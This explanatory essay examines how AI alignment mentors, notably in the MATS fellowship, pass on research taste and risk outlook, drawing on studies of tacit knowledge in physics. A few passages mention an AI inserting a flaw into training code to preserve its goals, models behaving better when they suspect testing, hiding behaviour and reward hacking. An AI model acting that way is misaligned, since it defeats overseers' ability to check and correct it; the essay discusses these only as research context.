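# How alignment mentors pass on research taste and outlook on risk

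## Mentors, mentees and what is meant by taste and risk outlook

AI alignment is the technical problem of getting highly capable AI systems to act in ways compatible with human values, even in conditions their developers did not foresee. It is part of AI safety, a wider effort to prevent harm from AI that also includes company procedures and public standards. Navaie (2026) draws roughly this distinction in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Many alignment researchers learn their trade from a mentor, an experienced researcher who guides a newcomer's project. The newcomer, or mentee, learns methods from the mentor and may also pick up judgement that the mentor has never put into words about which problems deserve a year of work, which results to believe, and how frightened to be of AI.

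People learn so much of this from other people partly because the written material is thin and scattered. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who reasoned about machines far more intelligent than humans, and then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned such worries into five research problems. These included reward hacking, where a system collects its reward without doing the task its designers intended, and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check. The agenda is ten years old but has produced few textbooks. Much of the thinking is in forum posts, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, perhaps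 losing some of what universities do well.

The other reason is that the field's central predictions concern systems that do not exist yet. An engineer can load a test beam until it breaks, but, as Navaie points out, nobody can ethically "test to failure" when the failure might be harm on the scale of a civilisation. Researchers therefore rely on argument and on experiments with present models, which may not resemble later ones. A mentee can check in an afternoon whether a given technique detects a lie in a current model, and if the mentor guessed wrong, both of them will know. But the largest questions cannot be checked this way, so a newcomer has to start from somebody's judgement.

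### Where mentoring happens

The best documented setting is MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security), a research fellowship in Berkeley and London. Its summer 2026 cohort had places for 120 fellows and 100 mentors and was the largest to that date, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. The autumn round lasted ten weeks and ended on 4 December. The next one runs for twelve weeks, from 19 January to 10 April 2027, at 40 hours a week. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows should expect to meet their mentor for at least one hour a week and exchange messages more often.

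That is a guaranteed minimum of 12 hours out of 480, but practice varies a good deal. MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists the programme's streams (research groups under one or more mentors). Some biosecurity mentors offered a single weekly meeting of 30 to 60 minutes, while two or three hours a week was not unusual at the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical non-profit. Fellows also see each other every day, and most meet weekly with a research manager on the MATS staff, so the mentor is only one of the people who could change a fellow's outlook over the twelve weeks. The relationship with the mentor can last longer than the programme, though. Fellows may apply for a further 6 or 12 months with their mentor's endorsement, and about 80% of those who apply are accepted.

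Streams also differ in who picks the problem. The mentors of one cybersecurity stream assign the direction and let fellows choose their tactics. In the Anthropic stream, researchers pitch projects at an opening session, and fellows try some out for about a week and state their preferences. Whoever pitched the project becomes the primary mentor and main decision-maker on its milestones. One biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude, subject to agreement that the project is useful and viable. Fellows who choose from a mentor's list get little practice finding problems themselves, but they see which ones an experienced person thinks are worth considering.

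Doctoral supervision is older than programmes like MATS, which compares applying to its streams with applying to PhD supervisors. A doctorate takes years rather than weeks, usually under one main supervisor, and the department and examiners may hold quite different views. Inside AI companies, the mentor is often a manager or senior colleague and may not be called a mentor. Some skills are hard to learn outside these companies. John Teichman, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025, reports that outsiders cannot study the work of building safety methods into production models, and that senior people able to supervise are scarce everywhere.

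These settings overlap. Staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI mentor fellows. MATS said in August 2026 that it had 631 alumni and that 75% of those who finished before 2026 were working in AI safety or security. A fellow's mentor may well later become their colleague, referee or boss.

### The terms

*Tacit knowledge* is what a person can do or judge but has not put into words, or cannot. The usual example is riding a bicycle. An example closer to research is someone who glances at a training curve, suspects a bug, and only finds the reason an hour later. Teichman's examples from policy work are political timing and a feel for how institutions behave, which he says people cannot get from reading alone. The difference between "has not" and "cannot" matters because a mentor who has merely never been asked could still write the knowledge down.

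*Research taste* means the intuitions and judgement that guide open-ended research decisions. *Research Taste*, on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, defines it more briefly as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. If a project has two weeks left and time to investigate only one of two oddities in the data, taste is what leads an experienced researcher to choose one and feel fairly calm about dropping the other. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has mentored about 60 MATS fellows, thinks people mostly learn it. MATS says applicants to the fellowship's empirical track now take one or two standardised assessments of taste and technical skill before any mentor reviews their applications, so its staff evidently believe they can score at least part of taste.

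*Risk outlook* is a person's sense of how likely, how soon and in what way advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. Two researchers might both call themselves "quite worried" but have different outlooks. One might expect AI to match human workers within five years and fear that a small group will use it to seize power, while the other expects that to take thirty years and worries about systems that slip out of anyone's control.

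*P(doom)* is the informal name for a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent loss of control. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 answers in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* have a median of 25% and range from 5% to 95%. Part of that spread comes from the wording of the question. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that this need not make the future bad. Another would not count an outcome as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence. Two people who expect much the same future can therefore give very different numbers, and a mentee who starts repeating a mentor's number has not necessarily adopted the mentor's outlook.

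A *threat model* is a specific account of how an AI system could cause serious harm. For example, a company might let its AI write most of the code for training the next model. The AI slips in a flaw that preserves its own goals, and the reviewers, who have stopped reading closely, approve it. Researchers can use a threat model to decide where to look (here, at code review), which they can't do with a probability alone.

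The last two terms describe where a belief comes from. An *inside view* is a belief reached from one's own model of a question, before adjusting for what others think. (Forecasters use the phrase differently, for a judgement made without checking how often similar things happen.) *Deference* is holding a belief because someone trusted holds it. A mentee who can explain step by step why training by reward might produce a system that tries to please its grader has an inside view on that point, while one who believes it because the supervisor does is deferring. Nearly everyone does both, often within a single argument, and deferring to people who know more is not shameful. It becomes a problem when people lose track of which beliefs they borrowed, because three colleagues who took a view from the same mentor can seem to have reached it independently.

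### Four things that may pass, and an invented pair

Besides technique, mentors pass on broadly four things to their mentees: how to choose problems, what standards of evidence to apply, how pessimistic to be, and how to approach publication. The first two are mostly matters of taste, and the third is a matter of risk outlook. The fourth involves both, because it includes a view on *infohazards*, true information whose spread could cause harm.

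Two hypothetical mentees, Ruth and Daniel, join a fellowship in the same week, know equally little and get the same reading list. One paper on the list reports that a language model behaves better when the prompt hints that the model is being tested.

Ruth's mentor runs experiments at an AI company. The mentor spends most of their first meeting on that paper, asks whether Ruth could reproduce the result on a second model by Friday, and doesn't discuss the theoretical papers. Ruth infers that a good problem is one that yields a result within a week. When the effect appears in the second model, the mentor asks for a baseline and more varied prompts, and is satisfied once she has them. She describes safety as difficult engineering, in which people usually find and fix the faults. The write-up and code go online as soon as the write-up is readable, so that other teams can catch mistakes.

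Daniel's mentor, an independent theorist, asks what the experiment could show about a system clever enough to recognise every test. Daniel has no answer, and begins to distrust any result on current models without an argument that it should carry over to stronger ones. He gives up his planned experiment for a mathematical question that might take two years. The mentor never mentions a probability, but he says "if we're still around" when he talks about the 2030s, and Daniel notices. Later, Daniel accidentally finds a prompt that makes a model hide its behaviour more reliably. His mentor suggests showing it to four people and keeping it off the internet.

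After twelve weeks the two mentees disagree under all four headings, and each could defend their new position using the shared reading list. Their mentors asked some questions and left out others, and were satisfied with answers at different points, but neither mentor argued for a position.

The example assumes that Ruth and Daniel started out alike, but real mentees have a say in who mentors them. MATS makes its offers by combining the mentors' rankings of applicants with the applicants' rankings of streams, so a pessimistic theorist may end up with applicants who were already pessimistic. *Influence* means that the mentor changed the mentee, and *selection* means that the two came together because they already agreed. Someone who met Ruth and Daniel only at the end of the programme could not tell which had happened.

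### What kinds of evidence exist

To tell them apart, a researcher would have to record mentors' views, record mentees' views before they meet their mentors, and check some months later whether each mentee had moved more towards their own mentor's views than towards those of the other mentors. No published study in alignment research appears to have done this, although there could be one under an unexpected title, or an unpublished one in some programme's private files. In a comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights*, an organiser offered to share, only in private, data on attitudes measured before and after AI safety hackathons.

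The closest published evidence comes from a lecture. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed a Harvard audience before and after a talk by Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He spoke for 13 minutes on why AI might kill everyone, then answered questions for about 48 minutes. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming largely unimpeded AI development, rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the topic beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 75% did not change theirs. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

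So an hour with a confident speaker can change the risk estimate a newcomer gives that same evening. It is hard to say how far this applies to mentoring. The audience had chosen to come, some may have felt pressure to give the expected answer, and nobody asked them again a month later. Mentees get far longer exposure, which could mean a larger effect. But many of them have read about AI risk for years before they apply, which makes them more like the group whose estimates mostly stayed the same.

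For *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, the interviewer wrote to AI researchers five or six months after a one-to-one interview and asked them, yes or no, whether it had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The answers indicate whether the effect persisted, which the Harvard survey could not show, but they rely on people's own account of what changed them, and an interview is very different from an apprenticeship.

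Ordinary surveys are more common and record views at a single point in time. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 15% of the AI experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" agreed that "we can always just turn off the AI", compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Learning the field's concepts may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them. The figures are consistent with either explanation and don't include who taught whom.

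Mentors in the MATS fellowship score fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and "mission alignment". MATS's unsigned analysis *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single common factor accounts for 60 to 69% of the variation in these scores across four cohorts. Mentors who rate a fellow as able also tend to rate the fellow as committed. The scores record the mentor's opinion of the fellow, so they don't show what the fellow believed in week one or week twelve.

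Another source is testimony, which includes essays in which researchers describe how they formed their views, mentors' advice, and interviews such as Teichman's, which he calls a synthesis of impressions and not a quantitative study. Testimony is the only source on what happens in meetings between mentors and mentees, but people cannot reliably report influences they did not notice. Outside observers have mostly studied other parts of the field. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic study of how the community's ideas spread, examines web forums, career advising, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, but does not examine mentoring separately. Studies that follow mentors and mentees over whole careers come from other sciences.

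## How unspoken knowledge passes between scientists

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. He is usually quoted as saying, in *The Tacit Dimension*, that "we can know more than we can tell". He explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A batsman attends to the ball while relying on the feel of the bat, and he misses the stroke if he looks at the bat instead. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, calls the awareness of the ball focal and the awareness of the bat subsidiary, and argues that nobody can be aware of the same thing in both ways at once. To explain a skill, people have to attend to parts of it that they normally only rely on, and those parts then stop working as they did. Saying the word "table" twenty times while attending to one's lips has a similar effect.

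He also cited experiments in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shocks, but when asked which syllables preceded them, they named the wrong ones. Recognizing syllables is very different from making research decisions, but if something similar happens there, a mentor may sincerely give the wrong reason for dropping a project.

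Polanyi thought unspoken knowledge passes by example. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he describes an apprentice who trusts the master's way of doing things without being able to say why it works (the passage is reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*). By watching and imitating, the apprentice "unconsciously picks up the rules of the art", including rules the master does not know he follows. The apprentice has to imitate somewhat uncritically, because judging the master's method takes skill the apprentice doesn't yet have. An apprentice who defers in this way will also copy the master's bad habits.

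Polanyi points out that a teacher's instructions always leave a gap, which the pupil closes by working out what the teacher must have meant. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not tell them. brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2020) quotes Polanyi describing the stated rules of an art as maxims, useful to people who already have some practical grasp of it. One such maxim, "Pick a tractable problem," is a helpful reminder to an experienced researcher, but a newcomer can't do much with it.

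Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, found something similar in the way physicists learn theory. In the 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he describes students who have read a chapter and believe they understand it, but cannot do the exercises at the end. They know that force equals mass times acceleration but not how to find the forces in a new situation. They learn how by working through solved problems, which Kuhn called exemplars, until they can see how a new problem resembles an old one. Scientists do the same in research. Galileo saw that a ball rolling down one slope and up another resembles a pendulum. Christiaan Huygens then treated a real pendulum, with its weight spread along its length, as many of Galileo's ideal pendulums joined together, and Daniel Bernoulli found a way to treat water flowing out of a tank like Huygens's pendulum.

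They had no rule for telling which features made these cases alike. This kind of knowledge can stay tacit even when all the solved problems are in print and nobody is hiding anything. Exemplars may be a better model for research taste than Polanyi's bicycle, since an experienced researcher remembers many past projects and tends to react to a proposal by thinking of the one it resembles.

### Seven laboratories and a laser

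In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed a particular piece of knowledge from one group to another, which neither Polanyi nor Kuhn had done. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got above about half an atmosphere. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

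Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in touch with one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. Four of the twelve links that carried useful information involved someone moving to another laboratory for a period. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

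In an interview for Physics Today's *Q&A*, he gives an example of what the documents left out. A circuit diagram shows that a capacitor connects to the top electrode, but not that the lead between them has to be short. People working from the diagram stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the long lead stopped the laser from working. People who had visited another laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode, which they could copy without knowing why it mattered.

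Contact also spread a mistake. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossible, and Collins estimates that it lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

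Some of the knowledge that scientists kept to themselves could have been put into words. The laboratories were competing, and some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors who didn't know what to ask didn't learn it. Collins also says he chose a case that suited his argument, a new experimental technique that nobody had learned as a student. He doesn't claim that it was impossible to build the laser from written sources alone. All but one of the twelve links also involved some connection besides the laser, such as earlier exchanges of information, a former colleague or, in one case, having been best man at a wedding. Because the people who received the knowledge were already connected to those who had it, it is hard to separate influence from selection.

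### What the visits changed in Glasgow

Collins later studied two groups that were trying to help each other. The quality factor, or Q, of a material measures how slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire of up to 400 million. Teams at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Australia tried to repeat the measurement, but according to Collins's *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million before the summer of 1999. Some Western physicists wondered whether the Russians had special crystals, and others doubted the figures.

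In 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group tried 20 ways of suspending it over three weeks without getting a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him about it, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that the piece was not as good as he had said. He brought another in the summer of 1999. He and the group spent about 90 hours together in the laboratory over a week, and then measured a Q above 100 million. A Glasgow physicist later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

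Much of what the group learned was mundane. The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread or wire inside a vacuum chamber, and the hard part is stopping energy from leaking into the suspension. The Glasgow group had been using steel piano wire and pumping the chamber down for two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov used fine silk thread, kept it as short as he could, and pumped for about half as long, because a rougher vacuum was enough to identify bad arrangements. He greased the thread by drawing it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Russians had published a book that mentioned a film of fat and showed a very short suspension, but a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic.

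The group's leader thought the main thing they had learned from Checkhov was patience. When several runs in a morning gave the same figure, they used to be tempted to accept it. Checkhov would spend days changing one thing after another by tiny amounts before he believed a number. The group learned this standard of evidence by watching him continue when they would have stopped.

The visits also changed what the group believed well before they changed what it could do. After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow physicists were convinced that the Russian result was right, although they had never seen a high reading. They stayed convinced through months of failure and the problem with the wrong crystal. Their leader attributed this to Checkhov's evident skill, because whatever he predicted at the bench came true. Without that trust they might well have given up. They turned out to be right, but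 an equally skilful visitor could have kept them attached to a wrong result for another year. An Australian group briefly mentioned repeating the measurement independently in July 1999, with a tungsten wire, so personal contact was probably not the only way to reproduce the result.

### Which kinds could be written down

For Collins, tacit knowledge includes tricks people deliberately keep back and details an expert leaves out without realising the other person needs them. It also includes things that are easier to show than to describe, habits neither party has noticed, and abilities such as speaking grammatically, which people have without knowing how they do it. Collins thought none of this last kind had passed between the Moscow and Glasgow groups, because they already shared the language of experimental physics. Sociologists have made related arguments about veterinary surgery and the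 design of nuclear weapons.

In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins reduced the scheme to three kinds. *Relational* tacit knowledge goes unsaid because one person is keeping a secret from another, doesn't know what the other doesn't know, or has never had reason to spell it out. *Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Physicists can write down how a bicycle stays up, but nobody can calculate fast enough to ride by the formula. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. Riding a bicycle through traffic, for example, depends on what drivers and cyclists in that city expect of each other, which varies from place to place and changes over time.

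Of these, only the relational kind could be written down well enough for a reader to perform the task. But the writer has to know which details to include, and usually finds out only when a stranger tries and fails. The sapphire paper suggests an easy improvement in which experimenters report how many months and attempts a result took at first, and how many it takes now. Somebody trying to repeat the work would then know how long to persist before doubting the result.

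Taber's (2013) review of the book presents the craft knowledge that limits transfer between laboratories as an example of collective tacit knowledge. The sapphire case doesn't fit that category very well. Collins's own paper now describes the silk, the short suspension and the pumping time, although he says there is no vocabulary for the right amount of grease. Most of what the Glasgow group lacked therefore seems to have been relational knowledge.

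### Feynman diagrams

Even theorists, whose work doesn't depend on equipment as work with lasers and crystals does, sometimes need more than a paper. In 1947 Enrico Fermi could not reproduce a calculation in a paper by Hans Bethe, though both were experts on the subject and had worked together during the war. He could do it only after they met and talked it through.

The historian David Kaiser studied a larger case, Feynman diagrams. These are line drawings of particles meeting and parting, in which each line and junction stands for a term in a long calculation. Richard Feynman presented them to a meeting of 28 theorists in the spring of 1948, and hardly anyone could follow him. Freeman Dyson, who had spent months talking with Feynman, published step-by-step rules for using the diagrams in 1949, so anyone with access to a library could read them.

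Even so, Kaiser's *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* recounts that the diagrams spread almost entirely through people. Dyson had joined eleven other young theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where a delay in finishing a new building put them in one office, and he taught them the method. They then left for teaching jobs around the country. Between 1949 and 1954, these postdocs and the people they trained submitted more than four-fifths of the articles using the diagrams in the main American physics journal. Over 80% of the authors were still students or postdocs when they started using the diagrams. Departments with no link to the network did not adopt them. At the University of Pennsylvania, a graduate student who wanted to use the diagrams was advised to change topic or leave graduate school, because nobody in town could teach the method.

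These counts show who used the diagrams, which is not quite the same as who was able to. A theorist at an unconnected department might have learned the rules from Dyson's papers and seen no reason to bother. If so, what the postdocs carried with them was partly a preference, a sense that a calculation ought to begin with a diagram, and that is closer to taste than to skill. A small group in the Soviet Union points the same way. They learned from print alone and became competent at one way of calculating with the diagrams, but they did not pick up the improvised uses that spread among people who met. (Whether advisers and students resemble each other more than they would have anyway is a matter for statistical studies, which have comparison groups that Kaiser's history lacks.)

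The diagrams also changed as they spread. Dyson and Feynman had designed them for the forces between electrons and photons, where each extra exchange of a photon contributes much less, so a theorist can stop after a few terms. For the strong forces inside the nucleus, the contributions grow and the method breaks down. Feynman warned Fermi in 1951 not to believe such calculations. Yet more than half of the diagram articles in those years were about nuclear topics, and fewer than a fifth used the diagrams for the kind of calculation they were made for. Physicists had kept the drawings and found other uses for them, such as sorting the new particles turning up in accelerators.

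Local schools formed that differed in how much they relied on Dyson's rules. Norman Kroll, one of the Princeton postdocs, taught his students at Columbia to use them. The rules mattered less at Rochester, and Geoffrey Chew's group at Berkeley all but dismissed them and hoped to replace the theory from which Dyson had derived them. Kaiser compares teachers' diagrams with those of the people they trained and finds a family resemblance in each pair. Students took after their own teachers even as the schools drifted apart, so a line of students who each follow their teacher closely can still end up working in a way the first teacher would not have chosen.

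### Turner's objection

If the learner doesn't receive a copy, we can ask whether anything was passed on at all. The philosopher Stephen Turner thinks social theorists have been too quick to say that something was. They use "tradition" and "practice" to mean a tacit understanding that members of a group share, and Turner (1994) argues that there is no plausible way for one person to transmit such an understanding to another. Learners see what other people do, hear what they say, and find out how they react to the learners' own attempts. Because each learner brings a different history to these experiences, they may not all form the same understanding. Turner says that attempts to explain how they could all form the same one lead to "ludicrous results", in a passage quoted in *The Habitual Conception of Action and Social Theory*.

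Similar behaviour doesn't show that the same unspoken knowledge passed from one person to another. Two drivers may always brake at the same moment, one because she watches the brake lights of the car in front and the other because he watches the gap. They seem to share a skill, but if the car in front has broken brake lights, she may brake late. Turner proposes instead that people have only their own habits. *Understanding the Tacit* (2013) describes these habits as the tacit part of a larger whole. The other parts are explicit, such as activities and performances, and individuals adjust their habits to them.

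One reply to Turner is that people can share a practice without having anything identical in their heads. Joseph Rouse, a philosopher who counts himself among those who had talked freely of practices, sets out Turner's criticism in *Two Concepts of Practices* and argues that it applies to only one way of understanding them. On his view, people take part in the same practice by holding one another to account, correcting some performances and accepting others. Turner (2007), in *Practice Relativism*, answers that nothing we need to explain requires practices to have this normative character. Collins would reply to Turner differently. He locates collective knowledge in society and thinks that individuals draw on it, so it never has to be copied from one head to another. Turner would presumably ask how they draw on it, if not by forming habits of their own.

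The case studies hold up fairly well against the argument. Contact with a working laboratory affected whether people could build the laser, whatever form the ability took in each person. In Polanyi's account of teaching, pupils must discover for themselves what the teacher could not tell them, which hardly requires them to end up with the same rule as the teacher.

Agreement on familiar cases is weak evidence that a mentee has taken on a mentor's judgement. Ruth, the invented mentee, and her mentor both like projects that give results within a week. The mentor may prefer them because they expose mistakes early, while Ruth may have come to prefer them because she dreads having nothing to show on Friday. For twelve weeks they would choose the same projects, and an observer would say that she had inherited the mentor's taste. They would first disagree over a project that was quick and certain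 to work but could not prove anybody wrong, which Ruth would want and the mentor would not. It would be safer to say that the mentee's choices have moved towards the mentor's over a certain range of problems, and to find out how far that range extends.

It is also harder to tell whether a mentee has learned research taste than whether a scientist has learned to build a laser, because a laser either works or doesn't. Without such a check, scientists who disagree about what the right result is cannot use the result to decide whose experiment was competent, a problem Collins calls the experimenters' regress. Pinch (2013) sees a tension between that idea and Collins's work on tacit knowledge, which takes a more realist view, and questions the conclusions Collins draws from some of his examples. Judgements about which alignment problems will matter in ten years have no comparable test, so a mentor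 and mentee can both feel that the mentee has "got it" when they have only established that they agree.

### A test for a mentor's judgement

One way to find out how much of a mentor's judgement can be written down is to try writing it down. The mentor explains their reasons while they are deciding, when the details are still fresh, and a newcomer sits in and asks about whatever seems odd. Someone with similar training who has never worked with the mentor then reads the written account and predicts which of, say, twenty project proposals the mentor would back. The mentor should not have discussed these proposals with anyone. For comparison, two other people make the same predictions, one without the account and one who has worked beside the mentor for a year.

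If the reader of the account does about as well as the close colleague, the mentor had simply never said that part of the judgement aloud. Likely examples are "I never trust that dataset", "expect the first ten runs to fail" and "that group's results tend not to hold up", which a mentor can easily say when asked. If the account fails, the next step is to add a set of past decisions, including projects the mentor turned down. If the reader improves with these cases but not with the rules, the cases are something like Kuhn's exemplars, which can be written down even though nobody can state the rule behind them.

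The remaining knowledge is whatever only the close colleague can predict. Some of it may be hard to put into words because it depends on reading a graph or a person quickly. Some may depend on what researchers in the field currently find interesting or regard as finished, so a written version would go out of date. A successful test shows that the knowledge can be put into words, but a failed one may only mean that nobody has yet asked the right question, as with the length of the thread in Glasgow. Predicting a mentor's choices also doesn't show that they are good ones. Someone who had learned to predict the source laboratory's advice on electrodes would have kept machining them more precisely than necessary.

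## What happens between mentor and mentee in alignment research

Most accounts of meetings between mentors and mentees come from a few people who wrote about their own on forums. Broadly, the mentor suggests or approves a problem, reacts to the first results, sometimes shows how they would continue, and decides throughout how much time to give the project. At each step, the mentee can learn something the mentor didn't say.

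### Choosing the project

A mentor who offers a list of six projects has left out many others, and the selection gives clues to the mentor's views. If all six could produce a result in twelve weeks, the mentor probably thinks speed matters, and if they all concern deception, the mentor probably has a threat model in which deception causes the harm. These inferences can be wrong, because the mentor may have listed only projects that fit the computing budget.

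Mentees learn from the changes a mentor makes to their ideas. Someone who proposes to test whether models lie about their reasoning, and leaves the meeting with a plan to test one kind of lie in one model, has learned how narrow a question should be. But the mentor may also have replaced the idea without either of them noticing. In *MATS Models* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a helper who asks for examples and restates what they have heard, but never suggests solutions or steers. He took this approach from Nate Soares. The helper holds back because an early idea is vague and "easy to accidentally smash and replace with some other story".

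Wentworth had changed his mind about how much choice a newcomer should have. In 2021 he took on an apprentice, Aysajan, who taught at a Canadian business school and had a doctorate in operations research. He wanted to find out whether he could train people to work on problems that nobody yet knows how to approach. The alternative was to search for people who already had all the skills, which he thought would become hopeless as the list of skills grew. If one candidate in ten has any given skill and the skills are unrelated, an employer has to test about a thousand people to find one with three skills, and about a million to find one with six. But teaching six skills should take at most about six times as long as teaching one.

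Wentworth had planned to screen applicants for basic technical skill and a compatible personality, then choose one at random so that he could repeat the experiment if it worked. Instead, he took Aysajan, who had posted on LessWrong asking to be somebody's apprentice. Wentworth acknowledged that people bold enough to do that may be hard to find again. He set no measure of success because he expected a good result to be obvious.

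Wentworth and Aysajan practised on hard problems outside AI, such as how to model a change in India's farm subsidies, because Wentworth considered alignment a difficult place to learn. In September 2022 Wentworth reported that this practice had never really got going. He had given Aysajan a lot of freedom over what to work on, and now thought he should have assigned the problems, especially early on, and taught him to choose them later. Another LessWrong writer who tried taking apprentices called it "a disaster" for most of the people involved.

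Neel Nanda's guide to studying the inner workings of AI models, *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), also advises newcomers who can't yet choose a good problem to "find a way to cheat", for example by getting one from a mentor or extending a published paper. This is sensible advice for someone who needs to learn to run experiments, but it also means that other people's choices have shaped how mentees see the field for months before they choose a problem themselves.

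### Reacting to results

A mentee brings a graph to the meeting. The mentor glances at the main result, asks for a baseline, and spends ten minutes on an odd point. The mentee can infer from this that the mentor expected the main result but doesn't believe it yet, and that the odd point might be worth a day's work. If the mentor ignores the odd point, the mentee may conclude that it is noise, although the mentor may not have seen it.

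Such reactions can teach even a rule that the mentor has already put into words. An exercise in *MATS Models* asks groups to design experiments that give them a useful way of looking at a system, rather than a yes or no to a single question. Wentworth could describe such experiments easily enough, but the description, like one of Polanyi's maxims, was not enough by itself, and the exercise relied heavily on him telling each group how well its ideas fitted it.

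Nanda's 2025 account of research taste suggests why a mentor's reactions are so useful. He includes even the choice of what to leave out of a write-up in taste, and he divides it into four ingredients. One is *intuition*, the quick feeling that an idea is exciting, boring or suspicious. His own tends to show up as excitement at unexpected structure and as a kind of flinch when something looks messy. Another is a *conceptual framework*, explicit knowledge of how the systems work, what people have found and which technique suits which question. A researcher can use it to explain a gut feeling or overrule one.

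The *strategic picture* is a sense of which questions matter, what people have already tried and what would count as a contribution. For Nanda this partly means asking what would make highly capable AI safer. Finally, *conviction* is enough belief in a direction to keep going through bad weeks. He warns that people usually acquire it well before their intuitions justify it. He says he often mentors people who start out too attached to flawed ideas, and seeing a few of those ideas fail tends to help them.

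The four differ in how much a mentee needs a mentor to acquire them. Nanda thinks people can learn the framework and the strategic picture fairly directly, by reading papers and talking to experts, and that conviction is more a matter of personality. Intuition is the hardest to acquire. He compares it to a neural network, which starts out making poor guesses and needs a lot of varied data to improve. A researcher's own projects supply that data slowly, much as in reinforcement learning, where a system acts and finds out later how well it did. A mentor's answers are more like the labels in supervised learning, where each example comes with the right answer.

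Without a mentor, researchers have to learn from the results of their own work, and how long that takes depends on the skill. According to *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, feedback takes minutes to hours on writing and debugging an experiment, weeks on whether to drop a direction, and months on whether an idea was any good. L Rudolf L, who interviewed researchers about what makes someone good at research, tried to estimate how much time a mentor saves. A big experiment might take a month, and a mentor can comment in detail on ten ideas in an hour, so the mentor is about 7,000 times as fast, counting every hour of the month, including nights. He still considers a mentor's feedback worse than feedback from reality.

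AI tools have probably reduced that ratio for some kinds of work. Nanda found his MATS fellows strikingly better in early 2025 than six months before, and attributed a good part of the improvement to better language models. But faster coding does little to shorten the time it takes to learn whether a project was worth doing.

Nanda suggests three exercises for learning more from a mentor's answers. Before asking a question, the mentee predicts what the mentor will say and why. If the answer surprises them, they try to find out what the mentor knew or noticed that they had missed. The mentee also restates the mentor's reasoning in their own words and asks what they got wrong, which Nanda calls one of his most effective ways of learning from people.

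Suppose a mentee has to choose between two experiments and predicts that the mentor will prefer the cheaper one. The mentor prefers the other, because neither outcome of the cheaper one would change what they did next. The mentee paraphrases this as a rule that an experiment is only worth running if some result would change the plan. The mentor agrees, except in the first two weeks, when it's fine to run experiments just to see what happens. The mentor might never have mentioned that exception if the mentee hadn't got the rule slightly wrong. Paraphrasing may also be the best of the exercises for catching the problem Turner raised, because Ruth could predict her mentor's choices every time without discovering that their reasons differed.

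The exercises are plausible, and Nanda is an experienced mentor. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025, reports that seven of Nanda's mentees were by then working at major AI companies. But there was no comparison group of mentees who skipped the exercises. L's interviews don't provide independent support either, since Nanda was one of the three people L interviewed in a structured way. Several of the others L spoke to pointed to peer review as a source of feedback besides mentors. They said that junior researchers read too much into their results, and that many stop after one round of review.

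### Showing how they would proceed

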